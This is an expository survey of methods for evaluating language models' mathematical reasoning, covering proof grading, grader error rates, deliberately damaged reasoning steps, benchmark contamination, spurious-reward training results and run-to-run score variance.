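A benchmark can also require a full proof and give points for the argument. IMO-Bench, which Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, has a short-answer test with 400 problems and a proof test with 60, both at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Half of the proof problems are basic and half are advanced, and experts grade each proof from 0 to 7. The table gives the percentage of correct short answers and the percentage of available proof points for some of the 2025 models.

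| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |

The difference between a model's short-answer and basic-proof scores does not show how many of its correct answers had bad proofs, because the two tests use different problems. Gemini Deep Think even scored higher on basic proofs than on short answers. Comparing models is safer, since they all took the same two tests. o3 and DeepSeek R1 scored almost the same on short answers, but o3 earned nearly twice as many points on basic proofs.

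*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used human graders to check the arguments behind models' correct answers to 112 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, so accuracy was a poor guide to which of the two argued better.

### What each kind of check costs and misses

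Expert grading is the standard for the other methods, but it is slow and experts miss things. Dekoninck and colleagues needed 13 judges and four weeks to grade 5,062 proofs. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge overlooked. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. The true error rate could be higher, because two judges who overlook the same subtle gap will agree.

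A language model can grade proofs far more cheaply than a person can, either with instructions in a prompt or after training on graded examples. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid $0.0016 per proof to grade with the open model GPT-OSS-120B and $0.162 with Claude Opus 4.7. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass or fail decision at least about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Each model also had a correct proof to refer to, so the result may not carry over to problems without a known solution.

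Model graders tend to be lenient toward work that looks right. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), one grader approved nearly three-quarters of the logically flawed university-level proofs. Other graders were too harsh on standard calculations in analysis, where human experts accept some unstated steps. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tested graders on human work, describes cases where the grader identified the student's key error but still gave too many points. A stricter scoring rule might fix such cases, since the grader had already found the error.

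Graders can be more reliable when each has a narrower task. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single general grader agreed poorly with people, while five specialized graders, one checking the answer and four checking for different kinds of faulty step, agreed well. That comparison used only 80 solutions.

Formal checking is the strictest method. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Such proofs are hard to write. In the 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, the best formal prover solved less than 19% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave valid proofs in words for almost 83% of a subset. They also cite Seed-Prover, a private agentic system, which reached 50% with formal proofs. Those figures predate the formally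 verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

A formal check also covers only what the model has formalized. A model that misreads "all but 30 rolls" as "30 rolls" can still pass, because its arithmetic is correct. The same limit applies to Sequent-Prover's solver-checked answers. A valid formal proof also doesn't show that an accompanying explanation in ordinary language is sound.

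### Measuring a grader's error rate

Before trusting a grader, a tester should compare its grades with those of experts on solutions like the ones it will grade. The agreement rate alone can mislead. In a test by Dekoninck and colleagues, only 36% of the proofs were correct, so a grader that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts 64% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1, which agreed with them 61.4% of the time.

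Grayzel's largest test shows what else to calculate. Three cheap models graded 1,000 olympiad proofs, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. The reported rates imply these counts:

| | Experts passed it | Experts failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Graders passed it | 265 | 45 |
| Graders failed it | 76 | 614 |

Agreement is (265 + 614) / 1,000, or 87.9%. If the two sets of grades were unrelated, they would still agree about 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

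kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.879 − 0.560) / (1 − 0.560) ≈ 0.72

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table also shows that the graders passed 45 of 659 bad proofs (6.8%) and failed 76 of 341 good ones (22.3%). A majority vote would have passed more of the good proofs but also more of the bad ones.

Even with this strict rule, 45 of the 310 passes were wrong, about one in seven. That share depends on how many of the proofs are good. If only 10% were good and the two error rates stayed the same, about 44% of the passes would be wrong.

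The error rates matter just as much when the aim is to count faulty solutions. Suppose 5% of a model's correct answers rest on faulty steps. This grader would flag 93.2% of the faulty solutions but also 22.3% of the sound ones, and so report a fault rate of about 26%. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.258 − 0.223) / (0.932 − 0.223) ≈ 0.05

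The correction works only if the error rates also hold for the new solutions, which is a reason to measure them separately for each model being compared. A model should also not grade its own solutions without such a check. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs.

An automatic grader whose average scores correlate highly with experts' may be good enough to rank models but too unreliable to certify a single proof. The grader of Luong and colleagues gave 14 models average scores that correlated with the experts' at 0.93 to 0.96. In a separate test, models had to sort single proofs into four grades, and the best got only 54.0% right. Averaging over 30 problems hides many individual mistakes, though the lower result may also reflect that models in the second test had no reference solution or grading guide.

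### Damaging a step on purpose

Grading shows whether the steps are correct. To see what happens after a step goes wrong, a tester can introduce an error into one step of a partial solution and have the model continue.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) damaged GSM8K's own solutions in five ways, using 100 problems for each. They had 13 models continue from the damaged text and compared their accuracy with that of continuations from the undamaged text. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

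| Model | Wrong sum | Changed unit | False claim by "the author" | Missing steps | Needless extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 | −18.0 | −8.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives half away. The damaged solution wrongly gives 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. On another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong sum a typo and recalculated it. Larger models generally withstood wrong sums much better than smaller models did.

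Two columns need careful interpretation. Some questions don't specify a unit, so a model that keeps working in seconds may give a correct answer that doesn't match the answer key, which is in hours. In the test with extra steps, the text kept the whole correct solution, which included the answer in the published example, so a model could score well by copying it.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, instead damaged each model's own chain of thought. They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. They intervened at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations each time. The seven interventions were:

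- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far
- random characters
- an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the start of reasoning about another topic

Most models gave the correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations almost every time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. The models had solved all the problems before, so some of the few failures may be ordinary variation. A tester can check for this by also continuing from the undamaged chain, as Aravindan and Kejriwal did.

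Models often wrote much more text to recover. For QwQ-32B, the Wikipedia paragraph made the chain 167% longer and a wrong step made it 16% longer, not counting the inserted text. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step from another model, so damage to the reasoning can't be the main reason for its longer chains.

Paraphrasing harmed accuracy most consistently, although it preserved the meaning. It also shortened most models' chains, by 44% for QwQ-32B. About 15% of the sentences in a chain normally expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", compared with under 8% after a paraphrase. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the paraphrase removed the doubt that helps models catch errors, and that the models continued in the more confident style. But a paraphrase replaces the whole chain so far, while the other interventions change or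 add one step, so the amount of new text may also matter.

Adding "Wait" after the damage on the logic problems tested the role of doubt directly. It raised the recovery rate by up to 20.5 points when the model had started on another topic, but by less than one point after a wrong step. Recovery from wrong steps was already high, which left little room for improvement.

### Did the model correct the step or ignore it?

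When a model still reaches the right answer after one of its reasoning steps is altered to contain an error, this is evidence of careful reasoning only if the model corrected the error. It may instead never have relied on that step.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried to tell these apart by damaging one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B and having another model sort more than 21,000 continuations into three groups. The table gives the results in percent for GSM8K, the knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

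| Benchmark | Accuracy without damage | Ignored the damage | Corrected it in writing | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

On grade-school problems, then, this model's survival rate of 96% was almost no evidence that it corrected errors. The model relied more on its written steps when problems were harder for it, and Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to difficulty. The kind of damage also mattered, at least on multistep arithmetic, where changed numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases and damaged words did so in at most about 24%.

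The last column is much more reliable than the two before it. When Jia and Mu reworded the sorting model's instructions, the share of surviving continuations it labeled as ignoring the damage ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people who sorted 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, and they often labeled a continuation as ignoring the damage when the sorting model had labeled it as a correction.

Reading can't detect a correction that the model makes without writing it down. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use a further test that doesn't depend on reading. They damage the step, the steps before it, or both, by slightly changing the numbers, and then make the model answer at once. Suppose the model gives its original answer these probabilities:

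| | Step intact | Step damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Earlier steps damaged | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Damaging the step alone changes the probability by only 0.01. When the earlier steps are damaged, leaving this one intact raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.70. The model can therefore use the step, but the first test does not reveal this because the intact earlier steps make it unnecessary. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects, here (0.01 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.255.

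To tell whether a model corrected a damaged step or ignored it, a tester can run each damaged chain twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once letting the model continue reasoning. If the immediate answer is wrong but the later one is right, the model relied on the step and then repaired it. If both answers are right and the step's True-Thinking Score is near zero, the model probably never relied on the step. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the model could have recalculated silently.

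Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's were decorative. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy in another model, so many of these steps were dispensable. But a step can be sound and useful to a reader without affecting the answer, for example if it double-checks a result.

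### Does training on steps make them sounder?

Step-level preference training aims to improve the reasoning steps, but better accuracy doesn't show that the steps have improved. Xie et al. and Xiong et al. both judged their training by final answers, and two of the solutions that Xie et al. present as successes contain false steps. Grading the steps before and after training would have been a more direct test.

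Preference pairs built from machine-made step labels may not teach a model to avoid faulty steps, because some graders trained on such labels have been poor at finding them. The existing step graders that Zheng and colleagues tested included Math-Shepherd, whose training labels score a step by how often it leads to a correct answer, much as a search does. These graders typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than one trained on human step labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on machine-made labels was also very poor at locating errors. The earlier finding that step-level reward models respond mostly to mathematical expressions adds to this concern.

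The closest positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a list of requirements for each problem, such as checking a condition before dividing. They trained a small model to score whole solutions against these lists, then used its scores as the reward. Replacing training on final answers alone with this method reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50 and skipped conditions from 232 to 113. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

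Gemini 2.5 Pro also supplied the scores for training the small model and judged the final results, so the training may partly have taught the model to meet Gemini's criteria. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found no bias toward their method. In their main result, 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems had at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% for training on answers alone. This result is more sensitive to judging errors, because with so many attempts a single mistake by the judge can turn a failure into a success. If a problem has 40 faulty solutions with the right answer and the judge wrongly passes 5% of such solutions, there is an 87% chance that it passes at least one.

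The experiment shows that rewarding the argument can change it. Preference pairs from a search may not have the same effect, because they reward steps that lead to correct answers, whether or not the steps are valid.

To test that, a developer could train one copy of a model on step-level pairs from a search and another on solution-level pairs from plain sampling. Experts who don't know which copy wrote a solution would look for faulty steps behind correct answers. They should compare the copies only on problems that both solve, because solving harder problems can raise a copy's fault rate. Suppose a model solves 50 easy problems, with faulty steps in 2 of the solutions, and after training it also solves 20 hard ones, with faulty steps in 10. Its fault rate would rise from 4% to 17%, although its reasoning on the easy problems had not changed.

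## Ruling out leaked test problems

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can raise an accuracy score without making the model better at new problems. Reading the model's solutions won't reliably reveal it, because a solution memorized during training can have the same correct answer and sound steps as one the model worked out.

### Three ways training data can resemble a test

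Suppose the bakery problem (7 trays of 8 rolls, 30 sold) is a test question. The training data could contain the exact problem, a paraphrase in which customers buy 30 of the buns, or another problem from the benchmark's training set, such as one about a florist selling tulips.

If the exact problem is in the model's training data, the model may recall the answer. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark by reasoning, and a random 30% of the problems have leaked. If it recalls every leaked answer, it scores 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%, but it will solve only 60% of new problems of the same kind.

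A paraphrase of a test problem in the training data can have the same effect as an exact copy if the model recognizes the problem in other words. A paraphrase is harder to detect because searching for matching text and testing the model on reworded versions of the problem may both miss it.

Benchmark makers often publish a training set separate from the test problems, and it is fair to train a model on it. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), which studies leaks in GSM8K, uses a model fine-tuned on 660 GSM8K training problems as its clean model. To make a contaminated copy, it continues the training with 660 of the 1,319 test problems mixed in. It uses the other 659 to measure how the copy does on similar problems it has not seen.

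Training and testing on problems from the same benchmark limits what a gain shows, because the two sets share a style, difficulty level and answer format. Xie and colleagues ran their searches on training problems from GSM8K and MATH, which their starting model had also been trained on. Their gains therefore show that the method helps with similar problems, but not that it helps with reasoning in general. A stronger test would use a benchmark whose training set was not used in either stage of training.

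### How paraphrased test questions leaked in 2026

In July 2026, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues disclosed such a leak in their own model, Soofi S, in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. Their dataset of paraphrased training problems from 25 benchmarks also contained paraphrased test questions from the science benchmark GPQA, including its GPQA-Diamond subset, in English and machine-translated German. GPQA has no training set, but its only set of questions has the default label "train" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and the team's software selected data by that label.

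The team tracked benchmark scores during training and saw nothing unusual. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually by 11.1 points, from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same period, scores rose by 9.0 points on MMLU-STEM, a test of scientific knowledge, and by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. These scores therefore can't show how much of the GPQA gain came from the leak.

Outsiders found the leak by reading the dataset, which they could do only because Droste and colleagues had published it. The team then found that test data from three other benchmarks had entered the dataset in the same way. They withdrew the GPQA scores and removed the affected questions. They now check each source against a list of approved training sets and search the final data for overlap with their tests.

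### Asking a model to finish the question

A tester without access to the training data can look for signs of memorization in what a model writes. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a test problem and let them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, including the condition that 2²⁴ be a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

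The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. MATH-500 is a set of 500 test problems from MATH, and AMC stands for the American Mathematics Competitions. The LiveMathBench results are for the May 2025 version of that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
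| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. This is strong evidence that the Qwen models had seen many of the MATH-500 problems, since a model can't work out the missing half of a question just by being better at math.

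The test is reliable only if the missing part of the problem is long enough. When models were given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama completed 10.0%. Both models were released before that competition took place, so they probably guessed short, predictable endings. If a model can't complete a problem, that also doesn't show that its training data were clean, because a model trained on a paraphrase may not be able to reproduce the original wording.

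### Why random rewards raised some scores

Contamination may explain a strange result in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with weaker or meaningless ones. The table shows the gains on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | About 29 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
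| The model's most common answer, only on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. For Qwen, both raised accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was too recent for the models to have seen, rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

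Some of the MATH-500 gain came from a weak baseline (see the section on accuracy gains). Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's standard chat format lowered its starting score, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the score it had without that format. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a different study that built wrong labels from a model's errors, and 16.4% of those labels were correct.

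Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out a useful behavior in Qwen2.5-Math-7B: writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterward. Before training, its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. If those two rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised accuracy from 49.4% to only 60.9%. That 11.5-point increase is about half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved too.

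### A test on newly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues argue that the random rewards led the model to recall memorized answers. If so, the gains should disappear on problems the model can't have seen. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. They trained models on 700 of the five-step problems and tested them on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems.

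Many answers were long decimals that a model would rarely match exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the right answer b, it was:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 26 and the model gives 26.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.74.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and beat the untrained model's best result from 16 attempts. Random and wrong rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined the model's performance.

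The researchers attribute the effect on memorized answers to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, here to within 20% of its earlier value. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average inside these limits. Clipping leaves a net downward push above the upper limit and a net upward push below the lower one. For a token with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, so both pushes are possible. For a token at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push is possible. Memorized answers contain many high-probability tokens, so random rewards can make those answers even more likely.

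Besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 in that they are pure arithmetic, with no words to interpret, and their correct reward gives partial credit. Because of these differences, the failure of random rewards on the new problems is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove that memorization caused the whole gain on MATH-500.

### Is memorization the whole explanation?

Later work found gains from random rewards that leaked answers are unlikely to explain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report such gains for Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen. They also argue that a model can't learn anything useful from clipping alone, and that a strong model benefits more because it writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident.

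In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this account on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one trained a little further on selected, task-focused text. They trained both on the same solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later version had written the solutions, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. Both had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by accident, so that number can't explain the difference.

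Memorized answers also cannot explain a gain on new problems. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had skills it rarely used, and that even training with random rewards could bring them out. The results varied widely between runs. In the best run, the later version learned from the earlier version's solutions and its score rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that setup was only 4.5 points. Reporting only that run would make random rewards look far more effective than they usually are.

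The evidence that MATH-500 problems leaked into the training data of Qwen models is strong because it includes test questions the models reproduced. But a gain from random rewards is not enough to show contamination, since it can also come from a better answer format or from skills the model already had.

### Why a shared base model doesn't cancel contamination

Contamination can affect the difference between two models' scores even when both come from the same base and so were trained on the same leaked problems, because one may produce memorized answers more often than the other.

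Suppose a base model has memorized the answers to 30 of 100 test problems but gives only 10 of them when asked. It solves 40 of the other 70 by reasoning, so it scores 50%. Further training raises its score to 70%, but only by making it give all 30 memorized answers. Both versions would score about 57% (40 out of 70) on new problems of the same kind.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with wrong rewards. On MATH-500, the correct answers became more predictable to the model, while the text as a whole became less predictable. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that the model had mostly learned the answer format. The researchers could also raise or lower performance on contaminated tests by adjusting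 certain neurons in the middle of the network.

Search-based preference training could similarly teach a model to rely on recall if the base model has memorized some practice problems. When a search checks final answers against a key, a step that leads to a recalled answer gets the same credit as one that leads to a worked-out answer.

A tester can check this by training another copy of the model on the same pairs, with the preferred step in each pair chosen at random. If that copy gains as much on the benchmark, the search's judgments did not cause the gain. Comparing the gains on old and new problems helps show whether memorized answers contributed.

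Testing several model families also helps, as Shao and colleagues recommend, because a leak may affect some more than others. Xiong and colleagues found that step-level pairs beat solution-level pairs by a similar margin on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Since Llama showed few signs of having memorized these benchmarks, leaked problems in Qwen's original training data are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

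### Problems published after training

A model can't have memorized a problem that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of the event.

The project also looked for contamination by comparing scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. One edition may be harder than the other, so the researchers used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if contestants at a given rank scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

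The adjustment assumes that problems harder for people are also harder for models. Besides leaked text, the gaps may reflect developers choosing settings or model versions by their AIME 2024 scores. Balunovic and colleagues also count this selection as contamination, since it too makes the score a poor guide to performance on new problems.

Even a new competition can contain problems that were already online. The researchers found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT 2025 problems online. These were mostly easy and had little effect on the results. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses all 33 problems from HMMT's February 2026 competition to reduce the risk of contamination, but this works only for models whose training data predate the competition.

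### Private tests and newly written problems

A private test keeps its questions out of public training data. But outsiders can't check the questions or reproduce the results, and Balunovic and colleagues object that some organizations have had special access to private benchmarks. Testing a model through its developer's servers also sends the questions to that developer.

Another option is to write new problems that resemble the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set designed to match GSM8K in style and complexity. If the two sets are equally hard and a model does much worse on the new one, it may have memorized the old one.

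Programs can generate unlimited new problems, either from templates, as in *GSM-Symbolic*, or from scratch, as with random arithmetic expressions. Templates change a problem's details but not the method for solving it, so a model can still benefit from having memorized that method. Random arithmetic avoids leaked answers but covers only a small part of what a benchmark like MATH tests.

### Searching for overlap

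A developer can search its training data for test questions and compare scores on the questions it finds with scores on the rest. OpenAI did this for the exams in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The differences were generally small and went in both directions, so OpenAI concluded that contamination had not greatly affected the overall results. But the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, and leaked questions that the search misses are counted as not leaked.

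Outsiders can search public web data instead. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found a GPQA question in a blog post that quoted it without the answer, and traced most of the GSM8K matches to a dataset on Hugging Face. Such a match shows only that a model could have seen the problem. A search for exact text can also miss paraphrases and translations like those in the Soofi S data.

Other detectors look for signs of memorization in a model's outputs. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested three of them on a Llama model that researchers had fine-tuned on test problems. On average, each detector rated a leaked problem as more suspicious than a clean one about 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After 156 steps of GRPO, one detector's average rose slightly to 54.7%, while the other two fell to 52.9% and 47.3%. A negative result from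 such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Contamination also affects programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bugs in public software projects, and a program tests whether the model's code fixes each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the two reasons OpenAI no longer reports scores on it.

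Experts reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features the description didn't include.

OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one bug from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a third task and its fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, but OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this.

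The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't mention, a capable programmer will probably fail it, while a model that has memorized the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included a required setting it had learned from the software's release history.

These examples show that leaks occurred, but not how many points they added to each model's score. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its search found fewer and milder leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

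## Ruling out chance and test settings

Using problems from a new competition protects a comparison from leaked answers, but competitions usually have few problems. AIME has 30, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model that happens to solve two more in one run appears to improve by almost seven points. Testers therefore have to check whether a gain is larger than chance would produce, and whether it comes from the model or the test settings.

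### How far a score moves between runs

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the 40-problem AMC 2023. They ran each model 20 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in sampling. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs.

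The upper figure of 15 points looks too high for a standard deviation. If attempts at 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of the score can't exceed √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 points, and the largest in the study's main results is 9.0. The 15 points may instead be the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

Even the smaller figures make a single run unreliable. One of the models, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two single runs would differ by more than five points nearly half the time. Averaging ten runs divides the standard deviation by √10, to 1.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks.

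### Did reinforcement learning help distilled models?

Several research groups had applied reinforcement learning to the same Qwen model and reported gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the results under uniform conditions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
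| Before reinforcement learning | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The gains of 10% to 15% reported for Open-RS disappeared in the retest. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved significantly across benchmarks, and that the other gains were within the starting model's normal variation.

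That standard is too strict for some of the models, because it compares an average of ten runs with the spread of single runs. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024. Run-to-run variation gives that gain a standard error of √((4.8² + 5.5²) / 10), or 2.3 points, so lucky runs are unlikely to explain it. But STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, so most of its improvement did not carry over to newer problems.

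The same thing happened to Oat-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning without distillation. Its score rose from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. Gains from fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions carried over much better. OpenThinker, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gained 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025.

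These were small models from early 2025, and the results don't rule out improving a distilled model with reinforcement learning. Chen, Yang and colleagues later trained one for longer and raised its score on a programming benchmark by about ten points.

### What makes results unstable

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of this variation. They tested ten prompting and search strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, and compared twelve models using a single strategy, repeating each combination 30 times on each of six tasks. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a tester who ran each once could easily pick the weaker one.

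They then changed one possible cause at a time.

| Change | Average score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0 instead of 0.7 | Little change | No smaller |
| Clearer prompts and better answer extraction | Higher | About the same |
| A perfect judge of partial solutions | Higher | Smaller |
| More reasoning effort | No reliable gain | No smaller |
| A larger model from the same family | Higher | Smaller |

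The temperature result fits the server effects described at the start, where server load changed a model's output at temperature 0. Some of the strategies also involve random choices that the temperature setting doesn't control.

The result for the judge matters most for search. In a test where a model had to combine four numbers to make 24, three search strategies relied on the model's own ratings of partial solutions. When Potatmitis and colleagues replaced those ratings with correct ones, all three strategies scored higher and varied less. These strategies searched at answer time, but search-based preference training can use the same kind of self-evaluation to label its pairs, so rating errors may make training less stable too.

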